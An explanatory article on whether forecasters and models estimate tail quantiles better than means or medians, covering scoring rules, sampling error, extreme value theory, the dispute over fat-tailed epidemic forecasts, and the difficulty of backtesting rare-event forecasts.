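# Do forecasters and models estimate tail risks better than central tendencies?

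## What it means to estimate a tail or a centre well

A forecast of an uncertain number can describe its centre or its tail. A central estimate gives a typical value, usually a mean or a median. A tail estimate gives a value that the outcome will rarely pass, such as the level a river has a 5% chance of topping in a given year. Forecasters in weather, finance and public health produce both kinds, and researchers now ask language models for both. Either kind could turn out to be more accurate. Most past outcomes lie near the centre, which ought to make the centre easier to learn, but a question about extremes may bring to mind possibilities that a question about the typical case would not.

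The answer affects what to ask a forecaster for and how a model should report its uncertainty. Someone who wants to know how much damage AI failures will do next year can ask for a best guess, or for a figure that the damage has only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. Similarly, a model can report a single number or a number with a bound. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) argue for ranges with a stated confidence level in *QuantSightBench*, a set of 1,000 numerical forecasting questions for language models. A range makes the uncertainty explicit and testable, and it is easier to elicit and grade than a full probability distribution.

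### Mean, median and quantile

Suppose an insurer wants to forecast the cost of its next water-damage claim. Most claims are small and a few are very large, so the distribution is skewed, with a long tail on the right. In this invented example, the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the median cost is $10,000, so half of all claims cost less than that. The mean, which weights every possible cost by its probability, is about $16,500 because the rare large claims pull it up. Only 31% of claims cost more than the mean.

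A quantile at level p is the value below which a share p of the probability lies, and a percentile is a quantile with its level given in per cent. The median is the 50th percentile. For the insurer, the 90th percentile is about $36,000, the 95th about $52,000 and the 99th about $102,000. Older research on judgement calls quantiles "fractiles". In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain the .25 fractile of a repair time as the number of hours such that the repair has just a 25% chance of taking less.

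Which of these numbers is the insurer's "best guess" depends on how it will be used. The insurer needs the mean to budget for thousands of claims, since the mean times the number of claims gives the expected bill, and an upper quantile to hold enough cash for one bad claim. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that it makes no sense to request "a forecast" without naming the value wanted, and then to grade the answers with whatever error measure is at hand. He illustrates the problem with a simulated asset price. A statistician who understands the process reports the true mean each day, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts the pessimist has a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error is smallest, on average, at the median, which in this skewed series is less than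 half the mean. Squared error is smallest, on average, at the mean, and it ranks the statistician first with 5.07, followed by the pessimist with 7.61 and the optimist with 22.73.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) sets out checks for means and quantiles in a common framework. For a mean, the errors should average zero over many forecasts. For a quantile, the check is the exceedance rate, the share of outcomes above the stated value. It should be half for medians and 5% for 95th percentiles. One very large insurance claim can shift the average error a long way, especially in a heavy tail, but it adds only one to the count of exceedances.

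For a range, the corresponding measure is coverage (or hit rate), the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A central 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th and should contain 90% of outcomes. Coverage can mislead anyone who cares about the upper end. Suppose 10% of outcomes land above the interval and none below. Coverage is exactly right, yet outcomes exceed the stated 95th percentile twice as often as they should. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, therefore require an interval to have the correct share of misses on each side.

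### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

All of these counts test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts and their outcomes, so a single case proves little. For example, one $60,000 claim does not refute an estimated 95th percentile of $52,000.

Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that it depends only on the forecast, not on the outcome. Forecasters are overprecise when their distributions are narrower than their knowledge warrants, and too many outcomes then fall outside the stated ranges. Distributions that are too wide are easy to produce and do well on a naive test that only counts misses. Qin and Andriushchenko note that a model whose every interval ran from minus infinity to plus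 infinity would never miss. The usual aim in the forecasting literature is therefore to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Calibration alone does not show which forecaster knows more. Gneiting and Resin give an example in which each outcome scatters around its own centre with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres vary from case to case with the same standard deviation. A forecaster who knows each centre can state 90% intervals about 3.3 units wide, while one who knows only the long-run spread must state intervals about 4.7 units wide. Both are perfectly calibrated at every level, but the forecaster with the narrower intervals is more accurate, meaning that the forecasts as a whole come closer to what happens.

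Good average calibration can also hide bad forecasts. Suppose half of the insurer's claims come from flats and half from houses, and 20% of the house claims but none of the flat claims exceed the stated 90th percentile. Overall, 10% of claims exceed it, as they should, but the stated figure is wrong for every customer. For this reason, Allen and colleagues treat a correct overall rate as a minimum requirement and look for ways to test calibration conditionally, which in practice often means testing it within groups of similar forecasts.

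### Scoring a quantile

Accuracy needs a score. The standard one for a single quantile is the pinball loss, which Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, call the quantile loss. For a stated quantile q at level p and an outcome y, it is

- p × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above q,
- (1 − p) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

Lower scores are better. Suppose the insurer states a median of $10,000 and a 90th percentile of $36,000, and the claim comes to $30,000. The median scores 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000, and the 90th percentile scores 0.1 × 6,000 = 600. If the claim had come to $60,000, the median would have scored 0.5 × 50,000 = 25,000 and the 90th percentile 0.9 × 24,000 = 21,600.

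The unequal weights make the average loss lowest at the true 90th percentile. Raising a stated 90th percentile by one dollar adds 10 cents to the loss for every claim below it and subtracts 90 cents for every claim above it. These effects balance when nine claims lie below the stated value for each one above. At the median, the weights are equal and the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

Raw pinball losses at different quantile levels are not comparable. An insurer that knew the true distribution of claims would still have an average pinball loss of about $5,600 at the median, $4,800 at the 90th percentile and $1,400 at the 99th. The loss at the 99th percentile is small because of the formula and the shape of the distribution, so it is not evidence of skill in the tail. A fair comparison measures each loss against the loss of a benchmark forecast at the same level.

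To grade a whole distribution, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Berrisch and Ziel write it as twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1, and in practice one can approximate it with the 99 percentiles. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the equivalent definition

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

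where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and the second term is 1 from the outcome upwards and 0 below it. The CRPS is a strictly proper score: a forecaster gets the lowest expected value only by stating the distribution they believe. The pinball loss at one level is proper in a weaker sense, because a single quantile does not pin down the rest of the distribution, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes. Two forecasts with the same 90th percentile get the same loss at that level however much they differ elsewhere. Between the two lies the interval score, which *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes as the same idea sampled at only two levels, the ends of an interval.

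A good CRPS is only weak evidence that a forecaster estimates the tail well. In the insurance example, the levels above the 95th percentile contribute less than 3% of a perfect forecaster's score. Berrisch and Ziel note that one forecaster may be more accurate in the centre and another in the tails. A single average over all levels hides this difference.

### Why "better" depends on the yardstick

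Suppose a forecaster states a median and a 90th percentile for each of 100 quantities. With perfect calibration, 50 outcomes would exceed the medians and 10 would exceed the 90th percentiles, but the actual counts are 54 and 25. The medians are better calibrated in absolute terms, with an error of 4 percentage points compared with 15 for the 90th percentiles. They are also better calibrated in relative terms, since outcomes exceeded them 1.08 times as often as expected, compared with 2.5 times for the 90th percentiles.

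Suppose the forecaster also gives 99th percentiles, and 3 outcomes exceed them. In so small a sample, the excess over the expected 1 could be luck, but this example assumes it is not. The absolute error is 2 points, half the error at the median, yet the rare event happened three times as often as forecast. The table applies these rates to the insurer's claims, assuming they hold in the long run.

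| Stated quantile | Stated exceedance rate | Actual exceedance rate | Absolute error | Ratio of actual to stated | Value stated | Correct value | Average pinball loss added by the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 54% | 4 points | 1.08 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $20 |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | $19,600 | $36,000 | $1,000 |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | $65,600 | $102,400 | $300 |

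For the same forecasts, the ranking of the three estimates depends on the measure. The 99th percentile estimate is the best by absolute error, but the worst by the ratio and the furthest off in dollars. The 90th percentile estimate is the worst by added pinball loss.

Work on machine-learning models more commonly uses absolute error. For example, Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, measure quantile calibration error as the average absolute gap between stated and observed shares over 100 evenly spaced levels. Near the edge of a distribution, this gap can only be small in one direction. If a forecaster's 99th percentile is so high that no outcome reaches it, the error is only 1 point, but a median that high gives an error of 50 points. Any apparent advantage of tails on this measure is therefore partly due to this limit on the error.

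For rare events, the ratio of the actual probability to the average forecast probability is more informative than the difference, because both probabilities shrink towards zero as the threshold rises, and so does the difference, however wrong the forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration in the tail by requiring the ratio for exceeding a threshold to approach 1 as that threshold rises. The definition also requires that, among the outcomes that pass the threshold, the distances beyond it match the forecast. An exceedance rate does not measure those distances. If 5% of claims exceed $52,000, a forecast 95th percentile of $52,000 passes its check whether those claims cost $60,000 or $600,000.

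The ratio also has weaknesses. It depends on whether one counts outcomes above or below the percentile. In the example, outcomes exceeded the 90th percentiles 2.5 times as often as stated but stayed below them 0.83 times as often, which looks like a much smaller error. The ratio is also unstable far into the tail, since one exceedance more or less in 100 cases changes it by 1.0 at the 99th percentile. A study that compares tails with centres should report both the gap and the ratio.

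Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that evaluators must choose a score that suits the use.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who recommend asking for tail estimates often conflate three claims. The narrowest is that tail estimates are better calibrated than central ones. Testing it requires both kinds of estimate from the same forecasters for the same quantities, the outcomes, and a stated measure of calibration.

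Another claim is that asking forecasters about tails improves their whole forecast. A researcher could test this by having some forecasters state extremes before they give a median, having others give the median straight away, and comparing the medians, or the full distributions by CRPS. Checking whether the tails are well calibrated would not test the claim. Thinking about a disaster might improve someone's median even if their figure for the disaster is far too low, and people with well-calibrated tails might have given equally good medians without the extra question.

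The third claim, that tails matter more for decisions, depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of error. If a dollar of shortfall costs the insurer nine times as much as a dollar of idle cash, the reserve with the lowest expected cost is the 90th percentile, because the costs have the same 90-to-10 weighting that defines the pinball loss. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the best reserve is the 99th percentile. If both errors cost the same, it is the median, and the tail has no special importance. A high shortfall cost is a reason to want an upper quantile, but it doesn't make the available estimate of that quantile accurate. Insurers with high shortfall costs also have the most to lose if claims exceed the estimated 99th percentile three times as often as stated.

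## What statistical theory says about estimating means, medians and upper quantiles

An insurer estimating a 99th percentile usually starts from past claims. Statistical theory describes the typical error of an estimate from such a sample, and how that error compares between an upper quantile and a mean or median. The theory covers estimates calculated from data rather than judgement, but a forecaster who relies on remembered cases also has a finite sample with few extremes.

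### Sampling error inside the data

The simplest estimate of a 95th percentile from 1,000 independent observations is the 950th smallest. In large samples such estimates scatter around the true quantile in roughly a bell curve, as *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), a guide to analysing user data, explains. The spread of that curve is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q)

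Here n is the number of observations, p the quantile level, q the true quantile and f(q) the probability density at that point. The numerator is the sampling error in the share of observations that fall below q. Dividing by the density converts this into an error in the estimated quantile. Where observations are sparse, a small error in the share produces a large error in the quantile.

Further into the tail, the numerator shrinks but the density shrinks faster, so the standard error grows. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard error in units of σ/√n is 1.00 for the mean, 1.25 for the median, 2.11 for the 95th percentile and 3.73 for the 99th. Estimating the 95th percentile as precisely as the mean therefore takes about 4.5 times as many observations, and estimating the 99th takes about 14 times as many.

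Skewed data give a similar ranking if the tail is not too heavy. With 1,000 past claims from the invented distribution in the previous section, the insurer's standard error would be about $400 for the median, $680 for the mean, $3,500 for the 95th percentile and $12,100 for the 99th. These errors are about 4% of the true value for the median and the mean, 7% for the 95th percentile and 12% for the 99th.

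### When the mean is the hard one

The ranking can change when the tail is heavy. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the probability of exceeding x is x^(−α), where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, the variance is infinite and the mean is 3, near the 81st percentile.

| Quantity | Normal: standard error × √n, in units of σ | Pareto: true value | Pareto: standard error × √n |
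|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 3 | infinite |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 95th percentile | 2.11 | 7.37 | 21.4 |
| 99th percentile | 3.73 | 21.5 | 143 |

*Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) points out that the usual central limit theorem needs a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution lacks when its index α is 2 or less. When α is between 1 and 2, the error of the sample mean shrinks like n^(1/α − 1), while the errors of the quantiles shrink like n^(−1/2). At α = 1.5, the mean's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a quantile.

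With enough data, then, the 95th percentile is easier to estimate than the mean, but this can take a lot of data. With 100 observations, the median absolute error is about 0.5 for the mean and 1.4 for the 95th percentile, and the two are equal only at roughly 50,000 observations. If each error is divided by the true value, they are equal at a few hundred. The median error also doesn't reflect rare, large errors in the mean. In about 2% of samples of 100, a single observation above 300 adds more than 3, the value of the true mean, to the sample average but barely affects the sample's 95th percentile.

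The median is easier to estimate than either the mean or an upper quantile, with a typical error of 0.07 at 100 observations. So when the tail is heavy, an upper quantile is easier to estimate than the mean, but not the median. Heavier tails also make the quantile harder to estimate. For samples of 50 to 1,000, *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) calculates that both the bias and the variance of a quantile estimate grow as the tail gets heavier. For the centre of a symmetric distribution, *Interpolated Quantile Estimation* (2025) finds that the sample mean is the best estimator within its class when tails are light, but not when they are heavy.

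An analyst willing to assume a shape for the tail can estimate the mean more precisely. If the data are known to be Pareto with a minimum of 1, the analyst can estimate the index from all the observations and calculate the mean and quantiles from it. With a true index of 1.5, the standard error is then 6/√n for the mean and 14.7/√n for the 95th percentile, so the mean is again easier to estimate in absolute terms, and the two errors are equal relative to the true values. *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (2012) develops a less demanding method that models only the tail, and tests it on simulated samples of 100 to 2,000 with the same index. The quantile is thus easier to estimate than the mean mainly for analysts who do not trust a tail model, though even they need one to estimate quantiles beyond the data.

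### Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

A sample of 100 claims contains no direct information about the level that one claim in 10,000 exceeds. Extreme value theory supplies a formula for the missing part of the tail. One approach splits the data into blocks, such as years of daily rainfall, and keeps the largest value in each. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) states the theorem behind it: for independent draws from one distribution, if the suitably rescaled maxima settle into any non-trivial limit as the blocks grow, that limit is a generalized extreme value distribution,

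P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape.

Keeping only the maximum discards the second-largest value in a bad year, even if it exceeds the maximum of every other year. The alternative is to keep every observation above a high threshold u, which makes use of more of the data, as *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) notes. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, gave a method for this that works under a condition all common continuous distributions meet. Balkema and de Haan had proved in 1974 that, under such a condition, the excesses over a rising threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution. If a share ζ of observations exceeds the threshold, the tail is approximately

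P(X > x) ≈ ζ (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is a scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. As Allen and colleagues explain, a positive shape means a power-law tail, zero means exponential decay, and a negative shape means that the tail ends at a finite upper limit. For a power-law tail, the shape is one divided by the tail index, so the Pareto distribution above has a shape of 0.67.

A return level is a value that outcomes exceed with a stated small probability s, so it is an upper quantile. Solving the tail formula for x gives

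x = u + (β/ξ)((ζ/s)^ξ − 1).

Hydrologists use formulas like this one to draw flood frequency curves. The table applies the formula to an insurer with 5% of claims above a threshold of $50,000 and a scale of $25,000.

| Shape ξ | Level exceeded by 1 claim in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $94,000 | $170,000 | $265,000 |
| 0.2 | $97,000 | $198,000 | $358,000 |
| 0.3 | $102,000 | $236,000 | $504,000 |
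| 0.4 | $106,000 | $286,000 | $738,000 |
| 0.5 | $112,000 | $354,000 | $1,118,000 |

Raising the shape from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 4% to the 1-in-100 level and 41% to the 1-in-10,000 level. The data rarely pin the shape down that closely. With k observations above the threshold, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. An insurer with 1,000 past claims has 50 above the threshold, so an estimated shape of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.18, and one standard error in each direction covers nearly the whole table. (In a real fit, a higher shape usually comes with a lower scale, which softens the effect somewhat.)

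The theorems also describe a limit that no finite threshold reaches. Raising the threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer observations for fitting it.

### The dispute over point forecasts

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median toll was 76,000, the mean 4.9 million and the 99th percentile 137.5 million. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the roughly 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated a shape parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. A shape parameter above 1 implies an infinite mean. Because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, they used it as an upper limit in the model and estimated a mean of about 7 million.

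Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that single-number forecasts of fat-tailed variables make no sense. Forecasting a mean relies on the law of large numbers, by which the sample average approaches the true mean as the sample grows. A variable with a tail index of 1 or less has no finite mean. Just above 1, the average converges extremely slowly. At an index of about 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to match the gain in reliability that 30 observations bring for a normal distribution. They suggested treating any variable with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

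Even a correct mean can be far less typical than in the insurance example: in one of their log-normal distributions, 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. Compounding makes such distributions common. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a Pareto tail with no finite mean, because the toll depends exponentially on the rate. A small error in forecasting the growth rate can therefore make the forecast of deaths wrong by a large factor.

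Cirillo and Taleb instead propose studying the tail itself and planning for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they set the height of dykes. They report that the estimated tail index stayed stable when they drew random subsets of 30 epidemics from the 72. But the quantiles can still be very uncertain when the index is stable. In their fit, the 99th percentile is roughly 220 million deaths. Changing the shape parameter by one standard error in either direction, with the scale held fixed, moves that percentile to about 50 million or 1 billion. The argument that sample averages converge slowly applies to means but not to medians, which a sample can locate well even when the mean is infinite.

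Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, replied that this criticism attacked a straw man, because serious modellers summarize a skewed quantity with a full predictive distribution. They added that a distribution has no single worst case, only centiles, so someone must still decide whether to prepare for an outcome with a 0.1% or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost. They also argued that extreme estimates of the harm from a disease should be compared with extreme estimates of the harm from the countermeasures.

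They also objected that the 72 epidemics were the most noticed ones, and that thousands of others might have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo answered that extreme value theory deliberately concentrates on the largest events. That answer holds for the shape parameter, which depends only on epidemics above the threshold, but not for the percentiles. If there had been 1,000 epidemics with over 1,000 deaths, and all the missing ones were small, the same fit would put the 99th percentile below 3 million deaths instead of at 220 million. The number of catastrophes per century would be unchanged, but the percentile would describe a larger set of epidemics.

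The infinite mean is also open to doubt. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 death tolls and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, could explain them equally well. When he simulated 72 log-normal events, they showed the same graphical patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, and its estimated index kept rising as he raised the threshold. There are too few events to establish whether the mean is finite or to estimate its value if it is.

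In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Taleb about point forecasts, calling them "close to useless", but considered forecasts of whole distributions "really hard". He also disagreed with a columnist who had criticized an epidemiologist's forecasts because past death tolls came in below their upper bounds. Gelman argued that an upper bound should usually turn out too high.

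The dispute also covered forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to events and are scored for accuracy. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had dismissed their use for assessing tails. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant for that. The organizers chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that the question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their training methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody had tested how rare events must be for this to happen. But they argue that their critics also need probabilities, because anyone who takes one catastrophe warning seriously and dismisses another as frivolous is tacitly judging which is more likely.

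*The Probability Conflation*, a rejoinder by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), separates the probability of passing a threshold from the harm beyond it. A probability lies between 0 and 1, but the matching threshold in a Pareto tail has no upper limit, because it is proportional to the probability raised to the power −1/α, where α is the tail index. Halving the probability multiplies the threshold by 1.6 if α is 1.5, and by 4 if α is 0.5. A small error in the probability can therefore become an unlimited error in the quantile. The harm beyond the threshold is also unknown. In the Pareto example, the 95th percentile is 7.37, and outcomes above it average 22.

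Skill at predicting exceedances can provide information about expected harm, although they conclude that it provides none. The expected harm from events above a threshold is their probability times their average severity, so a better estimate of the probability is useful when the average severity is roughly known. Under a very heavy tail, it usually isn't. A hospital deciding whether demand will exceed its beds can act on an exceedance probability alone, but an insurer that must pay the whole loss also needs an estimate of severity.

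### Assumptions that fail for AI risk

Standard extreme value methods extrapolate from past events by assuming that future ones come from the same distribution. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo doubt this even for pandemics, because growing global travel makes past intervals between outbreaks a poor guide to current risk. AI systems and their uses change much faster. If losses had a Pareto tail of index 1.5 and their typical scale doubled every year, a loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded this year would have a 2.8% chance next year and an 8% chance the year after. A credible forecast of harm may also lead developers or governments to prevent it.

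The methods need many comparable events as well. To estimate a shape parameter of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, an analyst needs about 170 events above the threshold, or 3,400 in total if the threshold is the 95th percentile. No such record exists for severe AI harms, and the same scarcity makes tail forecasts hard to check. Which events to count is also unclear. Taleb, Richman and colleagues observe that "war" can mean 200 casualties or a million, and "AI incident" is at least as broad. As with the unrecorded epidemics, adding thousands of trivial failures would lower every percentile of severity without making the world any safer.

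Using a single tail formula also means assuming that the same process produces moderate and extreme events. AI harms could come from software faults, deliberate misuse or systems acting against their operators' intentions, and an analyst may learn little about one kind from records of another. In a made-up example, 99% of incidents are routine failures with exponentially distributed losses averaging $1 million. The other 1% have a separate cause, and their losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1, starting at $1 million. A sample of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of the second kind, and if it contains one, that incident has an even chance of costing less than $2 million and looking routine. An analyst who fitted the routine failures correctly would put the 1-in-10,000 loss at about $9 million, but the true figure is $100 million. Repeated trials of one fixed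 model on one fixed set of tasks come much closer to meeting all these assumptions, which is why researchers have tried extreme-value forecasts on rare model behaviour.

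## Why tail forecasts are hard to check

With 100 independent forecasts, chance typically moves the share of outcomes above the forecast value by 5 percentage points at the median, 2.2 at the 95th percentile and 1.0 at the 99th. These are the standard errors √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share expected if the forecasts are calibrated and n is the number of forecasts. The error shrinks in the tail, but p shrinks faster, so the error is 10% of p at the median, 44% at the 95th percentile and 100% at the 99th. Even a calibrated forecaster has a 37% chance of seeing no outcome above the 99th percentile in 100 cases.

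### How many forecasts a test needs

If outcomes exceed a forecaster's 99th percentiles 2% of the time instead of 1%, a test on 100 forecasts will usually miss the error. To keep the risk of rejecting a calibrated forecaster at or below 5%, the test must require at least four exceedances, and it then detects the doubled rate only 14% of the time. A similar test at the median would detect an exceedance rate of 65% instead of 50% about nine times in ten. A small study can therefore detect errors in the medians but miss larger relative errors in the 99th percentiles.

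If outcomes exceed a threshold 2% of the time instead of the forecast 1%, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 850 independent forecasts, with 14 or more exceedances as the cut-off. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 170 forecasts, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 8,500.

Bank regulators face this problem when they check a bank's estimates of the 99th percentile of its daily losses. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for 250 independent observations, about a year of trading. If regulators rejected every model with five or more exceedances (days when the loss is larger than the estimate), they would reject 10.8% of accurate models, which have a 1% chance of an exceedance each day, and accept 43.9% of models with a 2% chance. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the committee uses three zones. Up to four exceedances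 carry no penalty, five to nine raise the capital requirement progressively, and ten or more bring the largest increase. A model with a 2% daily chance of an exceedance has only a 3% chance of reaching ten.

Checking how far outcomes go beyond a percentile takes even more data. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated a test of expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a stated percentile. In one simulation, losses followed a normal distribution, and the forecaster had the 99th percentile right but put the average distance beyond it at half its true size. With a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%, the test needed 3,670 observations, or about 15 years of trading days, to detect this error 80% of the time. With a heavier-tailed distribution, it needed 4,406. For the same error beyond the 95th percentile, it needed 722 observations with the normal distribution and 867 with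 the heavier-tailed one, because five times as many losses fell far enough out to be informative.

All these figures apply only if outcomes are independent. If one storm damages houses in 20 districts, an insurer that underestimated the storm may record 20 exceedances because of one mistake. When forecasts come in groups of m and exceedances within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the exceedance rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as under independence. With 50 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, so the 1,000 forecasts give as much information about the rate as about 208 independent ones.

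Outcomes can also depend on each other over time. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) explains that financial analysts use Kupiec's test to check the total number of exceedances and Christoffersen's to check whether an exceedance today changes the chance of one tomorrow. Forecasts that look several periods ahead overlap, which makes their errors depend on each other even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. Errors in forecasts four quarters ahead, for example, can be correlated with those up to three quarters later, and a comparison of two forecasters has to allow for this.

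### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts of extremes only after an extreme has happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after extreme events favours forecasters who always predict disaster.

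Suppose a river floods on 5 days out of 100. A careful forecaster gives a 50% chance of a flood on 10 days, including all 5 flood days, and no chance on the other 90. An alarmist predicts a flood with certainty every day. If we compare their forecasts only on the 5 flood days, the alarmist looks better, because that comparison leaves out the alarmist's 95 false alarms.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and noise with twice the variance of that part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another always gave the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows their average errors and CRPS. Lower values are better.

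| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Outcomes reach the top 5% largely through unpredictable upward noise, so even perfect forecasts look too low there. The reversal disappears when most of the variation is predictable. Grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome also avoids the problem. Outcomes then average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1, but −1.5 when the extremist does.

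The bias also affects forecasters' incentives. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after a catastrophe can exaggerate its probability at no risk, because nobody checks the forecast if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

The same reversal appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time scored best across all quarters, but a simpler model with constant volatility scored better in the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

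A better way to emphasize extremes is to keep every case but weight part of the forecast distribution. The threshold-weighted CRPS takes the CRPS integral only above a threshold r. It penalizes false alarms, because a forecast that assigns a high probability to values above r scores worse when the outcome stays below r. In the simulation, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better).

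However, weighting adds little statistical power. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, ordinary scores detected the better forecaster at least as often as weighted scores did. If the threshold is very high, the sample may contain no outcome above it, and the forecast with the lighter tail then automatically scores better. For example, an event with a true probability of 2% has a 36% chance of never happening in 50 cases. If it never happens, a forecaster who said 1% each time scores better than one who correctly said 2%. Scoring at a single threshold has also reversed a ranking of language models.

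### What a score can reward

For some properties of a distribution, no score rewards honest forecasts, even with unlimited data. A score rewards honesty if its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the property's true value. Gneiting notes that such scores exist for means, quantiles (including extreme ones) and ratios of means, but not for expected shortfall.

A simple test rules out many properties. Suppose two distributions share the same value of some property, and forecasting that value gives the best expected score under both. If a coin flip decides which distribution produces the outcome, the expected score is the average of the two, so the same forecast must still be best. Variance fails this test because mixing two distributions with the same variance can change it. An outcome that is always 0 has zero variance, and so does one that is always 10, but a coin flip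 between them has a variance of 25.

No score reliably rewards an honest report of expected shortfall alone. However, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that a score can reward an honest report of expected shortfall together with the matching quantile.

No comparable remedy exists for the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved this by blending distributions. Suppose one distribution has an index of 3 and a second, with a heavier tail, has an index of 1.5. A score that rewarded honest reports would give a better expected score to a report of 3 under the first distribution and to a report of 1.5 under the second. As the second distribution's share of a blend rises from zero to one, the expected scores change gradually, so the two reports must tie at some share above zero.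 But every blend that includes the second distribution has an index of 1.5, however small the share, so a report of 1.5 should always have the better expected score. This contradiction shows that no such score exists. Under mild conditions, asking for a finite list of other quantities alongside the index does not help.

Asking forecasters for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The true distribution's expected score is never worse, but the difference can be too small to detect. Such a forecast can be made by mixing a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The expected score worsens by at most a constant times λ/(1 − λ), which approaches zero as λ does, but the heavier tail still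 dominates far enough out.

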